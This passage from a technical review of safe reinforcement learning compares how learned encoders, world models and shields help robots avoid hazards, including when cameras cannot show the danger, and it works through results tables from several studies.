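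The target for each state is the larger of the current cost and $\gamma$ times the score predicted for the next state, so every recorded step has a target even before the episode ends. A second loss trains the encoder so that a small network can predict the next embedding from the current one and the action. The policy receives the embedding as input. The learning algorithm raises the penalty for violations whenever their total exceeds a set limit, rather than using a shield to block actions.

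Because of this adjustment, costs tend to settle near the limit with any encoder, and a better encoder mainly increases reward. In PointGoal2, the average reward was 12.7 with both losses, 10.3 without the prediction of embeddings and 7.1 without the feasibility score. The average cost was between 9.4 and 10.0 in all three cases, with a limit of 10. When the policy received only the embedding, without the original state, the reward fell to 5.9, evidently because the encoder had discarded information that the task required. The advantage over other encoders grew as the limit became stricter. When the limit was above 30, there was almost no advantage over the two closest competitors.

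Cen and colleagues also tested encoders on three tasks with camera images. One competing encoder used a contrastive loss that matched two altered copies of the same image, with no information about violations. In a driving task, its agent earned almost no reward and incurred almost no cost. Encoders that learned to predict future costs did better, and the feasibility score gave the best results. A contrastive loss therefore needs safety labels to identify danger.

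### Letting the policy decide

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, started from a problem like that of the agent with priors that never left its corner. They trained agents to cross an island without entering the water and penalized every failure. Early penalties led an ordinary DQN agent to give every state a low value, and it ended up moving back and forth between a few cells. When the agent also received the distance to the nearest water cell, it explored widely and learned to reach the goal.

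A real agent has no such measurement, so Mani and colleagues train a network to estimate it. After each episode, they label every state with the number of actions that the agent took before it reached an unsafe state. If it never reached one, they use the length of a fixed horizon, 40 or 80 steps. The network outputs a probability for each possible number of steps, in groups of four, and its loss is

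$$-\log \mathfrak{S}_{\delta}(s),$$

where $\mathfrak{S}_{\delta}(s)$ is the probability that it gave to the recorded number $\delta$. The policy receives these 10 or 20 probabilities along with its normal input and remains free to choose any action.

The network can learn from a state that leads to different outcomes. If an agent acts at random in front of lava, the network learns that the probability of reaching the lava in one step is about a third, whereas a contrastive loss might pull the state's encoding towards those of safe states. The network can also handle aliased states, which produce the same observation, because its output then describes the mixture of those states.

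Like other labels based on outcomes, the step counts make a dangerous state look safer once the agent has learned to avoid the danger. Old records preserve the evidence of danger, but they come from policies the agent no longer follows. As a compromise, Mani and colleagues keep a fixed-size buffer and discard the oldest records first.

They added the network to four safe learning algorithms and trained them on four tasks with five runs each. The table shows results for one of them, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), without and with the safety representation.

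| Task | Performance | Violations or cost in training |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen in a robot hand without dropping it | return 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 drops |
| Drive in traffic without collisions | success 9% → 47% | total cost 2,715 → 1,997 |
| Reach a goal among hazards | return 6.25 → 11.63 | 1.61 → 1.49 per 100 steps |
| Press buttons in order among hazards | return 0.91 → 2.21 | 1.64 → 1.53 per 100 steps |

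Average performance rose and violations fell in all 16 combinations of algorithm and task, although results varied widely between runs. CPO's reward improved much more than its safety. Violations fell by about a quarter in the first two tasks but by only 7% in the two navigation tasks.

In the goal task, Mani and colleagues also replaced the lidar, which measures distances in a fixed set of directions, with a depth camera and then a colour camera. The gain in return was nearly constant across the three sensors, between 5.2 and 5.7 points. They conclude that safety representations matter more for complex inputs because the percentage gain grew from about 80% with lidar to 220% with the colour camera, but it grew because CPO alone did worse with cameras. The full cost rate fell by 7%, 13% and 15%. The reductions they report, 20%, 27% and 30%, match the part of the cost rate above 1.

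The estimates partly transferred to a new task. A network trained on the button task and then left unchanged helped a new agent learn the goal task faster. Training the network on the goal task gave better final results, because the hazards in the two tasks follow different patterns.

### Boundary or distance

For an episode of 100 actions that ends in a crash, the table shows how each method would label four of the actions, or the states in which the agent took them. The labels are based on the version of risk prediction that stores only the last pair, a horizon of 40 steps for the safety representation, and a $\gamma$ of 0.99 for the feasibility score.

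| Actions until the crash | Risk prediction | ADVICE | Steps to violation | Feasibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violation | unsafe | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | none | none | 5 | 0.96 |
| 50 | none | none | 40 | 0.61 |
| 100 | none | safe | 40 | 0.37 |

The graded methods take 100 labels from this episode and the binary methods take only one or two, which gives the graded methods a large advantage when violations are rare or expensive. But most of the graded labels are weaker evidence. An action that led straight to a crash was certainly able to cause one, whereas the state five steps earlier may have been harmless if a single careless action caused the crash. In that case, its score of 0.96 reflects the agent's behaviour more than the state itself.

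A graded target can also reveal dangers that a one-step label misses. When the car is at speed 5 with a wall 7 cells ahead, every recorded run crashes two steps later, so a network that predicts the number of steps to a violation will learn to give "no violation within the horizon" a probability near zero. That is good evidence that the state is irrecoverable, provided some of the recorded drivers braked as hard as they could. However, the network can miss dangers beyond its fixed horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. The track's entrance would look safe because the unsafe state is too many steps away.

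A graded target can be ambiguous if it is a single number. A feasibility score of 0.5 could mean a certain violation 69 steps away or an even chance of one now, and an agent should treat these cases differently. Cen and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by predicting a distribution over ranges of the score. Mani and colleagues also found a distribution more useful. When they gave the policy a single estimate of the current policy's probability of failure, it did no better than CPO alone. A distribution over steps, learned from the current policy's data, improved on CPO, and adding data from earlier policies helped further. They suggest that the single estimate didn't help because CPO already estimates future costs, so this result may not hold for algorithms that don't.

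A shield needs a boundary between the actions it allows and those it blocks, whatever the encoder has learned. If the encoder's output is graded, the designer can choose that boundary after training. ADVICE's encoder offers less choice because its embedding contains no direct estimate of risk and $K$ has only three useful values.

A learned representation and a safety critic can also work together. When Mani and colleagues added their representation to an agent whose safety critic already blocked risky actions, the agent learned faster. Contrastive training can also use $Q$ values instead of binary labels. *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation* (Yang, Xu and Zhang, 2025) uses them to supervise an encoder that separates information relevant to reward from information relevant to cost. The agent learns from recorded data, without risky exploration.

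*FOCAL*, another method for recorded data, turns a graded estimate into a boundary during training. It changes the policy to increase reward where its critics predict that the agent can stay safe, and to reduce the expected violation elsewhere. According to *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), FOCAL's safety depends on the accuracy of these critics, and the method does not guarantee that any individual state is safe.

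### What the agents could see

None of the four main methods was designed for partial observability, but some of their experiments hid part of the state. Zhang and Guo's simulated robots received a description of their state, and the island agent of Mani and colleagues saw the whole grid. Cen and colleagues used state vectors in six tasks and images in three, and they treated each image as the complete state.

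ADVICE is the clearest case of missing information. In the goal tasks, the car's input is 32 lidar readings, 16 for the goal and 16 for obstacles, with a range of 3 metres. Bethell and colleagues treat these readings as the state, although they leave out the car's speed and any obstacles further away. A slow car and a fast one at the same distance from an obstacle produce the same input, but only the slow car may be able to stop.

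The lidar in Mani and colleagues' experiments reports only the nearest object in each direction, so it misses a hazard behind a button. Their comparison of sensors comes closest to a test of how missing information affects safety, but it cannot isolate that effect because each change of sensor altered both what the agent could see and how many numbers it had to process.

All four methods estimate danger from the current observation, and two of them also use the proposed action. For the car with ADVICE, the encoder cannot infer the missing speed from a single set of readings, whether its training labels are binary or graded, but two successive sets would show how quickly an obstacle is getting closer.

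## How can an encoder learn safety from a history?

Two successive readings are not always enough, because some warnings come much earlier. In the two look-alike corridors, the agent may pass the red glow long before it reaches the lava. A belief carries such a warning forward. A recurrent encoder does the same with a learned function in place of the exact calculation:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

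The vector $z_t$ summarises the history up to step $t$. The losses used to train the encoder determine whether $z_t$ contains what the agent needs to know about danger, since the formula alone does not guarantee it.

### What a world model keeps from the past

Recurrent encoders of this kind are usually part of a world model, which also predicts how the summary changes after an action. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, use one in their method, Safe SLAC. One network, $q$, receives the last summary, the action and the new image, and outputs a probability distribution from which the program draws the next summary. A second network, $p$, has to predict that summary from the last summary and the action alone. The two networks roughly match the prediction and correction steps of the belief update. For each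 step, training minimises

$$-\log p(o_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}) - \log p(r_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}) - \log p(c_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1}, z_t, a_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big).$$

The first three terms are small if the summary contains enough information to reproduce the image, the reward $r$ and the cost $c$. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new summary is from $p$'s prediction. Safe SLAC extends an earlier method, SLAC, which had no cost term.

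The first three terms do little to make the encoder remember the glow. When the agent steps into the lava, the new image shows lava, so the encoder can reproduce both the image and the cost without any memory. The last term favours memory because $p$ must make its prediction before the image arrives. If the summary no longer records the glow, lava and floor are equally likely, and the term averages at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the summary still records whether the agent saw the glow on one occasion, this minimum falls to about 0.50.

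A reduction of 0.19 in the loss is small compared with the other terms. Each image in Safe SLAC has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 values in total. With the noise variance of 0.4 that Hogewind and colleagues chose, and colour values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.4 in one of these values raises the loss about as much as leaving the glow out of the summary. A large enough summary can hold both, but when space is short, training may favour visual detail over the warning.

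The encoder also learns to save information about the glow only if the agent sometimes takes the final step, because an agent that always turns back never finds out what the glow meant. The glow and the lava must also occur in the same training sequence. Safe SLAC trains on sequences of 10 steps, so if the glow appears 15 steps before the lava, no sequence contains both. The encoder may still retain the information for 15 steps when the agent acts, but it isn't trained to do so.

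### Recognising a violation and foreseeing one

Safe SLAC predicts an action's cost from the summaries before and after the action, and the later summary includes an image of the result. This teaches the encoder to recognise a violation that has just happened. But an image of the agent facing lava usually has a cost of 0, like an image of open floor.

A safety critic, $Q^c(z,a)$, predicts violations by estimating the discounted future cost of action $a$ from $z$, the encoder's summary of the history before it. But the critic's loss updates only the critic, so the encoder learns mainly to reproduce and predict. It gives undesirable and safe states different summaries only if the difference helps with those tasks.

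Like the method of Cen and colleagues, Safe SLAC penalises danger instead of blocking actions. Training subtracts $\lambda Q^c$ from the policy's objective and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ to the cost budget. Hogewind and colleagues first tried setting $\lambda$ from the critic's estimates, but these were so biased that the agent could not learn a safe policy, so they used the actual cost of each episode instead.

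Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, pursue a stricter goal than an average cost limit. They want every step to be safe, even though the agent doesn't know beforehand where the hazards are. A detector reports each violation as it happens, and a recurrent world model learns to predict the detector's output along with the image and the reward. On top of the summary, they train a function $B(z)$ to be positive when there is no violation and negative when there is one. With a linear version of their rule, it must also satisfy

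$$(1+\alpha)\,B(z_{t+1}) > B(z_t),$$

so that a positive value is never followed by a negative one. Each condition has a margin $\eta$, much like the margin in a contrastive loss, although it separates the values of $B$ instead of the embeddings.

This function treats an undesirable state as safe because no violation has happened yet, but the condition on successive steps can still mark it as risky. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 0.1, and $B$ is 0.9 when the agent faces lava and −0.1 when it stands in it. If the policy moves forward, the condition adds 1.15 to the loss. Training can reduce this added loss by making the policy turn away. It can also lower $B$ in front of the lava to 0.1, which reduces the added loss to 0.35. States from which the current policy runs into danger therefore tend to get lower values than other safe states.

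In Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, this loss changes the policy and $B$ but not the encoder. The encoder learns only to reproduce images and to predict rewards, violations and the next summary. If the encoder has discarded the information that distinguishes two states, $B$ cannot recover it.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, also leave the encoder to predict, but use the world model to look ahead before acting. Their summary has two parts, a recurrent state that carries the past and a code for the current observation. Decoders use both parts to predict the observation, reward and cost. At each step, the planner works as follows:

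1. It samples many sequences of actions, some of them from a policy trained for reward, and uses the world model to simulate each one.
2. It adds up the predicted costs of each sequence and scales the total to the length of a full episode.
3. If enough sequences stay below the cost limit, it ranks these by reward. Otherwise it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first.
4. It samples new sequences similar to the best ones, repeats this several times, and carries out only the first action of the final plan.

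The scaling makes the check strict. If a plan covers 15 steps, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, a plan passes only if its predicted cost is below 0.375. One clearly predicted violation therefore rules it out, even if the agent has used none of its budget. Planning can also reveal an irrecoverable state. With the car at speed 5 and the wall 7 cells ahead, every plan of at least two steps contains a crash, provided the model predicts the car's movement correctly.

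Huang and colleagues leave their safety critic out of this check to avoid errors in its estimates. A second version uses the critic to rank the plans that pass, which accounts for costs beyond the planned steps. Because planning takes time, a third version trains a policy on simulated runs of 15 steps and does no planning when the agent acts.

### Results from camera images

Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which a robot must reach a goal or push a box to it without entering hazards. The robot has a front-facing camera and a cost budget of 25 per episode.

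With three runs per task, Safe SLAC ended within the cost limit on every task except DoggoGoal1, where it was slightly above. Tripling the speed at which $\lambda$ adjusts reduced both cost and reward on DoggoGoal1. The results also suggest that memory was useful, since in PointGoal2 a policy given the recurrent summary earned more reward than one given a short stretch of recent history, and both met the cost limit by the end of training.

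The summary was of limited help in PointPush1, where the box blocks the camera as the robot pushes it, so the robot has to remember its surroundings. Safe SLAC and LAMBDA, another method that learns a world model from camera images, both stayed within the budget but earned little reward. Simpler methods with other sensors did much better, so the task was possible with the right information.

Zhan and colleagues compared their method with Safe SLAC and LAMBDA on the same six tasks. Their method had a lower cost per episode on all six, and its reward was similar or better in most cases. Its average cost per step over all of training was also lower on every task except PointGoal2. These comparisons do not isolate the contribution of $B$, because the methods also differ in their world models and policy training.

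Huang and colleagues report "nearly zero-cost performance" for SafeDreamer on various tasks in the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, whether the agent receives camera images or simpler sensor readings. That standard is much stricter than a budget of 25. They say earlier world-model methods failed to reach it because they made errors in modelling how safe the agent's current and future states are.

### Safety when the task is unknown

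In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent is not told which task it faces and has to infer it from the history. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) define safety for this situation in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*. They assume the agent sees the complete physical state $x$ and is uncertain only about the task. Their information state $s$ combines $x$ with the agent's belief over the possible tasks.

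They define the safety value of an action as the probability that the agent never commits a violation if it takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The version they use for learning is

$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma_h)\,g(s) + \gamma_h\,g(s)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\Big],$$

where $g(s)$ is 0 during a violation and 1 otherwise. This equals the probability of staying safe until a random end, if the episode stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$.

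The safety value identifies both undesirable and irrecoverable states. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.99 and the agent faces lava, moving forward has a value of 0.01 and turning has a value of 1. For the car at speed 5 with the wall 7 cells ahead, no action has a value above 0.02, because the car will crash within two steps.

Since $s'$ includes the updated belief, the value also accounts for what the agent could find out. Suppose going left is fatal in one task, going right is fatal in another, and the two tasks are equally likely. If the agent must choose between them immediately, each direction gives it at most a 50% chance of staying safe. If a harmless third action reveals the task, its value is 1.

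An exact belief is usually too hard to compute, so Li and colleagues train an encoder that turns the history into the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over $\xi$, a short vector that represents the task. The encoder's loss is the sum of a safety critic's loss, a reward critic's loss and a KL term that keeps the distribution close to a standard Gaussian, with no reconstruction term. Unlike in Safe SLAC, the safety critic's errors change the encoder, so training separates two histories if they require different safety estimates for the same state and action. However, the loss has no explicit margin, and training also separates histories that differ only in reward.

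At each step, the program draws one value of $\xi$ and scores the proposed action with the safety critic. If the score is below $1-\delta$, a second policy, trained only for safety, chooses the action instead. With $\gamma_h$ at 0.99 and $\delta$ at 0.05, for example, an accurate critic would trigger this switch when a violation is certain to occur within 298 steps.

The single draw is a weakness because it may represent a harmless task even when a dangerous one is more likely. The theory averages over all the tasks the agent considers possible. Averaging the critic's scores over several draws would be closer to the theory, and using the lowest of those scores would be more cautious.

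Li and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In the first experiment, the robot had to run either forwards or backwards without exceeding a speed of 6. In the second, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so about half the targets conflicted with the limit. This experiment had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks.

Li and colleagues compared their method with PEARL, a meta-learning method with no safety mechanism, and with a version of PEARL that penalises expected cost. Over three runs, PEARL earned high returns but often violated the limit. The penalty reduced violations, but only the new method kept them near zero, and it still earned competitive returns. They left out three other safe meta-learning methods because they could not get satisfactory results from them with the same amount of training.

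However, these experiments do not test the main idea. Within each experiment, the hidden task changes only the reward, not the speed limit or how the robot moves. Whether an action is safe therefore depends only on the physical state, so a safety critic with no memory could in principle do just as well. A better test would vary the speed limit between tasks and hide it from the agent.

### Checking the remaining budget

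*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) tested in-context reinforcement learning agents that often could not see the danger. Their network weights stay fixed after training, so they adapt to a new task only through their input, the growing history of all their episodes on that task. The encoder is a transformer that reads up to 1,500 or 2,000 recent steps together instead of updating a summary step by step. It can access an early warning directly, as long as the warning is still within this window.

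The encoder learns to predict the next summary, the reward and the cost of each action. In the lava grid, it would have to distinguish facing lava from facing floor, because moving forward has a cost only when the agent faces lava. The losses of the reward and cost critics also update the encoder. This training comes closer to separating undesirable states from safe ones than Safe SLAC's does, though it uses no labels for undesirable states and no margin between embeddings.

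The shield tracks the remaining budget, $B_t$, which is the episode's cost limit minus the costs so far. Four critics estimate the future cost of each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest estimate, $Q_C^+$. It then multiplies the action's weight by

$$\exp\big(-\max(0,\; Q_C^+(z_t,a) - B_t)\big).$$

Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and three equally likely actions have estimated costs of 1, 3 and 5. The shield changes their probabilities to about 71%, 26% and 4%. If all the actions exceed the budget by the same amount, the factors cancel out and the shield has no effect.

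The actual program is more lenient because it first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment. With a factor of 1.5, the action with an estimated cost of 3 would receive no penalty. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how much the safety margin can shrink in one step, but it applies to the budget before multiplication and includes the models' prediction errors. They state that the bound does not guarantee that a whole run is safe.

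They tested the shield in five environments. In SafeDarkRoom, a grid world, the agent sees only its own position. In Point and Car, the robot senses its own movement but not the goal or the obstacles. Goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and near the edges in the tests. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the robots had to run at target speeds that did not occur in training. The table shows how the results differed from those of SCARED, the same kind of agent without the shield or its extra training losses. The differences are averaged over a range of budgets and 100 test tasks.

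| Environment | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54% | −44% |
| Point | +36% | −2% |
| Car | +10% | −1% |
| Ant | +31% | −74% |
| HalfCheetah | −39% | −81% |

Kwon and colleagues also report average cost reductions of 25% for Point and 20% for Car, but they start averaging only when the shielded agent first had a lower cost than SCARED, which was the third episode for Point and the second for Car. Some of the other methods they tested did not reduce costs consistently, and others made the agent so cautious that it earned little reward.

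The shield can explain little of the improvement in Point and Car. Kwon and colleagues measured how often at least one candidate action passed the check while the agent still had budget left. With only one candidate, leaving the shield no choice, that action passed in 99.9% of decisions in Point and 99.5% in Car. The policy was already proposing actions within the budget, so the higher returns probably came from the encoder's additional training.

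In SafeDarkRoom, they tested the parts separately:

| Version | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.63 | 1.66 |
| Prediction losses, no shield | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| Shield, no prediction losses | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| Both, with one critic | 0.77 | 1.24 |
| Both, with four critics | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Training the encoder to predict made the agent more successful but not safer. Adding the shield without the prediction losses did not reduce the cost either. The agent's cost fell below SCARED's only when the shield used the improved summary, which suggests that the critics needed a better summary to evaluate actions well.

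The encoder predicted the next summary less accurately in HalfCheetah than in the other four environments. In about 20% of decisions, no candidate passed the check, and sampling more candidates hardly helped. This may explain why the robot became so cautious.

### When protection starts and when it fails

None of these methods can be relied on to protect the agent at the start of training. Safe SLAC first collects 60,000 steps of random actions to train its world model. The method of Zhan and colleagues also begins with random episodes, and they consider violations unavoidable in an unknown environment with a single camera. Their lower average cost over training is evidence of fewer violations overall, but it does not show how many happened early. SafeDreamer's cost model needs examples of violations before it can predict them reliably, so its planner cannot be relied on early in training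 either.

Li and colleagues' filter runs from the first training step, when its critic and safety policy are both untrained. The critic outputs a value between 0 and 1, typically near 0.5 for an untrained network. This is below any sensible threshold, so the untrained safety policy would probably take over most of the time. The published results include violations in test episodes at successive stages of training but omit those the agent committed while collecting its training data.

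In the four environments with continuous actions, Kwon and colleagues gave their shield only one candidate action during training, so it could not change what the agent did. In SafeDarkRoom, the shield could choose among all the actions, but its critics were still learning.

In a new task, a trained agent that cannot sense the obstacles and has no earlier record of them may again have to hit one to locate it. In Point and Car, the shielded agent at first had a higher cost than SCARED. It also earned more reward in these episodes, so it may have met more obstacles because it explored more.

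Protection can also weaken later. Kwon and colleagues ran the Point and Car agents for 100 episodes with an input window that holds only about 20. In Point, the cost per episode rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100. In Car, the return fell from 0.91 in episode 20 to 0.04 in episode 50. The window never exceeded its training length, so its size alone does not explain the decline. The agents may have done worse because the early episodes, in which they found the obstacles, had dropped out of the window. An agent that avoids obstacles after finding them adds no new collisions to its history, so the window gradually loses the evidence of where they are.

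## What happens when the sensors do not show the danger?

A history of observations contains evidence of a danger only if the sensors recorded it. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies robots whose cameras miss the danger or show it too late. It compares safety filters that have only a colour camera with filters that also have a sensor better suited to dangers the camera shows poorly, such as heat. The 2026 revision adds a second robot task.

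### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways observations can fall short. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the present state is already unsafe. For example, a pan of wax can be too hot and still look normal. In a prediction gap, the robot can recognise a failure once it has happened but cannot foresee it. Spilled rice is easy to see, but an opaque bottle looks the same full or empty, so an image does not show whether tilting it will cause a spill.

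Both gaps come from aliased states. In the wax example, a violation looks like a safe state. In the rice example, the violation is visible, but the undesirable state just before it looks like a safe one. A person can therefore label spills by watching a colour video, but needs a thermometer or a thermal camera to label overheated wax.

### A filter that avoids seeing the failure

For the problems involving heat, Kim and colleagues trained a recurrent world model on recorded runs, together with a classifier $\ell(z)$ that should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The classifier's errors also train the encoder, so training should preserve any evidence of danger in the images. They then used the classifier to learn a safety value,

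$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma$ close to 1, $V$ is roughly the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible. The filter simulates each proposed action in the world model. If the resulting value is at or below a small threshold $\epsilon$, a backup policy trained to keep $V$ high takes over.

Kim and colleagues first tried this on a simulated vehicle that burns if it stays on a hot plate too long. A thermal camera shows its temperature at all times, but the colour camera shows the burn only after the vehicle has left the plate. They placed the vehicle on the plate, cool and at rest. With both cameras, the backup policy drove it off in time. With only the colour camera, the policy kept it on the plate, where it overheated without the camera ever showing a burn.

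A small example shows how training can produce this behaviour. Suppose the classifier gives 0.5 to an image of an unburnt vehicle and −0.5 to an image of a burnt one. If the vehicle stays, the colour image never changes and the value remains 0.5. If it leaves, the model can only estimate what the camera will show, because the few recorded steps it starts from do not reveal how long the vehicle has been heating up. If the model assigns probability 0.3 to a burnt vehicle, leaving has a value of $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, so training favours a policy that stays.

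The same thing happened with a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm could move the pan only up or down. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs under human control and labelled the wax unsafe when its average brightness in the thermal image exceeded 0.75. In tests, a simple policy held the pan still, so only the filter could prevent overheating. The filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials with the colour camera alone, and in every trial with both the colour and thermal cameras.

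The difference in lift rate is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are 4–39% and 80–100%. But Kim and colleagues tested the best-performing version of each policy from its training run, so all the results may be somewhat better than those of a typical run. The lift rate also measures how often the robot chose the right action, which may not match exactly how often the wax overheated, because a trial could end when the learned classifier indicated a failure.

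### How much does an image reveal?

Kim and colleagues propose a test for finding an estimation gap before anyone relies on the filter. It estimates the mutual information between an image $X$ and the safety label $Y$,

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which measures its uncertainty before seeing the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the difference $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$ by $H(Y)$ gives 0 if the image contains no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines the label.

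The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate for images. Kim and colleagues therefore freeze the encoder and train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the encoder's output. They replace $H(Y \mid X)$ with the probe's cross-entropy $H(P,Q)$, which is the average of $-\log Q$ over held-out images, where $Q$ is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. An imperfect probe has a higher cross-entropy than the true remaining uncertainty, so

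$$I(Y;X) \ge H(Y) - H(P,Q).$$

The table shows this estimate, divided by $H(Y)$, next to the probe's accuracy.

| Task and measure | Colour | Thermal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, information | 0.182 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Vehicle, accuracy | 86.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Wax, information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Wax, accuracy | 87.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% |

A probe can be 87% accurate and still miss most of the unsafe images when they are the minority. Suppose 20 of 100 images show overheated wax, and melting is visible in only 7 of these. A probe that returns "unsafe" for those 7 and "safe" for the rest is right on 87 images but misses 13 of the 20 unsafe ones. Its normalised information is only about 0.25. A probe that always returns "safe" would be right 80% of the time and provide no information.

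Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, shows more of the gap. For the vehicle, it was 73.8% with colour images and 96.6% with thermal images. Tests of the world model's predictions showed less of the gap. These tests used the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. The colour-only model scored 0.927 when predicting the outcomes of recorded 16-step runs, compared with 0.967 for the model with both cameras, but it still produced a policy that left the vehicle on the plate.

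The information estimate has limits too. Adding a camera cannot reduce the true mutual information, yet the estimate for the vehicle fell from 0.909 to 0.903 when one was added, so small differences mean little. The wax estimate comes from only four test runs. The probe also uses the encoder's output for a single image, while the filter uses a history, so earlier images might still help even when the estimate is low.

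A low value can also have two causes. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) distinguishes between information that is missing from the observation and information that the encoder drops. A different encoder can recover only the dropped information. Because the probe uses the output of the world model's own encoder, the test alone cannot show which cause is responsible.

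### Training with a thermal camera, running without one

A thermal camera can help when the colour camera shows too little, and Kim and colleagues found that the wax robot needed one only during training. They built a third world model whose encoder received only colour images but whose decoder had to reproduce both the colour and the thermal image. After training, the filter ran with just the colour camera.

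| Input to the filter | Images reproduced in training | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | colour | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour | colour and thermal | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |
| Colour and thermal | colour and thermal | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |

The filter with the new model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its encoder's normalised information was only 0.15. The ordinary colour encoder scored 0.221, and the difference may be noise. An encoder trained to predict temperature would probably have detected any clear signs of it in the colour image, so the information was probably missing from the image rather than lost by the encoder.

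The robot could still learn what to do because choosing the safer action requires less information than measuring the danger. Suppose a colour image fits two thermal brightness levels equally well, 0.5 and 0.8, so the model's best guess is 0.65. If lifting the pan lowers the brightness by 0.1 and leaving it there raises it by 0.1, lifting is better in both cases. The model learns this effect from thermal images during training. In the new model's 16-step predictions, the F1 score for safety was 0.943, close to the 0.986 of the model with both cameras. Kim and colleagues say their results fit this explanation, but that they cannot tell whether the improvement comes from a better summary or from better predictions of what actions do.

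The model's timing did not improve to the same extent. With a thermal camera at run time, the filter usually intervened just below the brightness limit of 0.75. Without the camera, it intervened earlier on average, and the brightness at which it intervened varied almost three times as much. Choosing the right action is therefore a separate ability from timing it well. The ordinary colour-only filter also intervened at an average brightness below the limit, but its backup policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. Raising the threshold would have made this filter intervene sooner without teaching it to lift the pan.

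The wax task may be unusually favourable to this kind of training, because lifting is the right response at any dangerous temperature. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already proposed a broader use of sensors that are available only during training, giving their data to the world model, the value functions and other parts of the training process. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several such methods on simulated robots with safety limits. A method that only reconstructed the extra information from the camera image improved performance marginally. Performance improved more with their own method, which gave the extra information to the critics and to the reward and cost predictors, and trained the camera-based summary to match one that included this information. But the extra information did not help in every task.

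Learning to predict touch readings from colour images would probably not have closed the gap in the rice task. If a full bottle and an empty one look the same, the model still has to guess which one it is holding, and tilting is safe for only one of them. Kim and colleagues didn't test this combination and changed the threshold instead.

### Setting the threshold from recorded spills

In the rice task, a trained policy tilts an opaque bottle that may be full or empty. The policy proposes 16 actions at a time, and a world model simulates the result as eight future frames. A classifier gives each frame a probability of failure, and the shield uses the highest of the eight, $p_{\max}$. If $p_{\max}$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$, the robot carries out the first eight actions and plans again. Otherwise it holds the bottle still. One version of the model receives only colour images, and the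 other also receives touch-sensor readings.

Kim and colleagues also tested the two models' predictions on recorded sequences, and the F1 scores were close, at 0.988 and 0.991. The reported error rates imply that the models disagreed on about 1% of the sequences. Where they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times as often as the other. Many of the other sequences were probably easy to classify, for instance because nothing was about to spill or rice was already on the table.

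The colour-only model could represent a spill, but it gave many real ones a low probability. A threshold of 0.5 would let all of these through. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from failures that have actually happened:

1. Choose an acceptable share of missed dangers, $\alpha$. Kim and colleagues chose 0.12.
2. Collect unsafe examples that played no part in training. They used 50 runs in which the policy spilled rice.
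3. For each run, calculate $p_{\max}$ for the sequence of actions that led to the spill.
4. Sort the $n$ values from lowest to highest and use the $k$-th lowest as $\epsilon$, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. Here $0.12 \times 51 = 6.12$, so $\epsilon$ is the sixth lowest value.
5. At run time, accept a sequence only if its $p_{\max}$ is below $\epsilon$.

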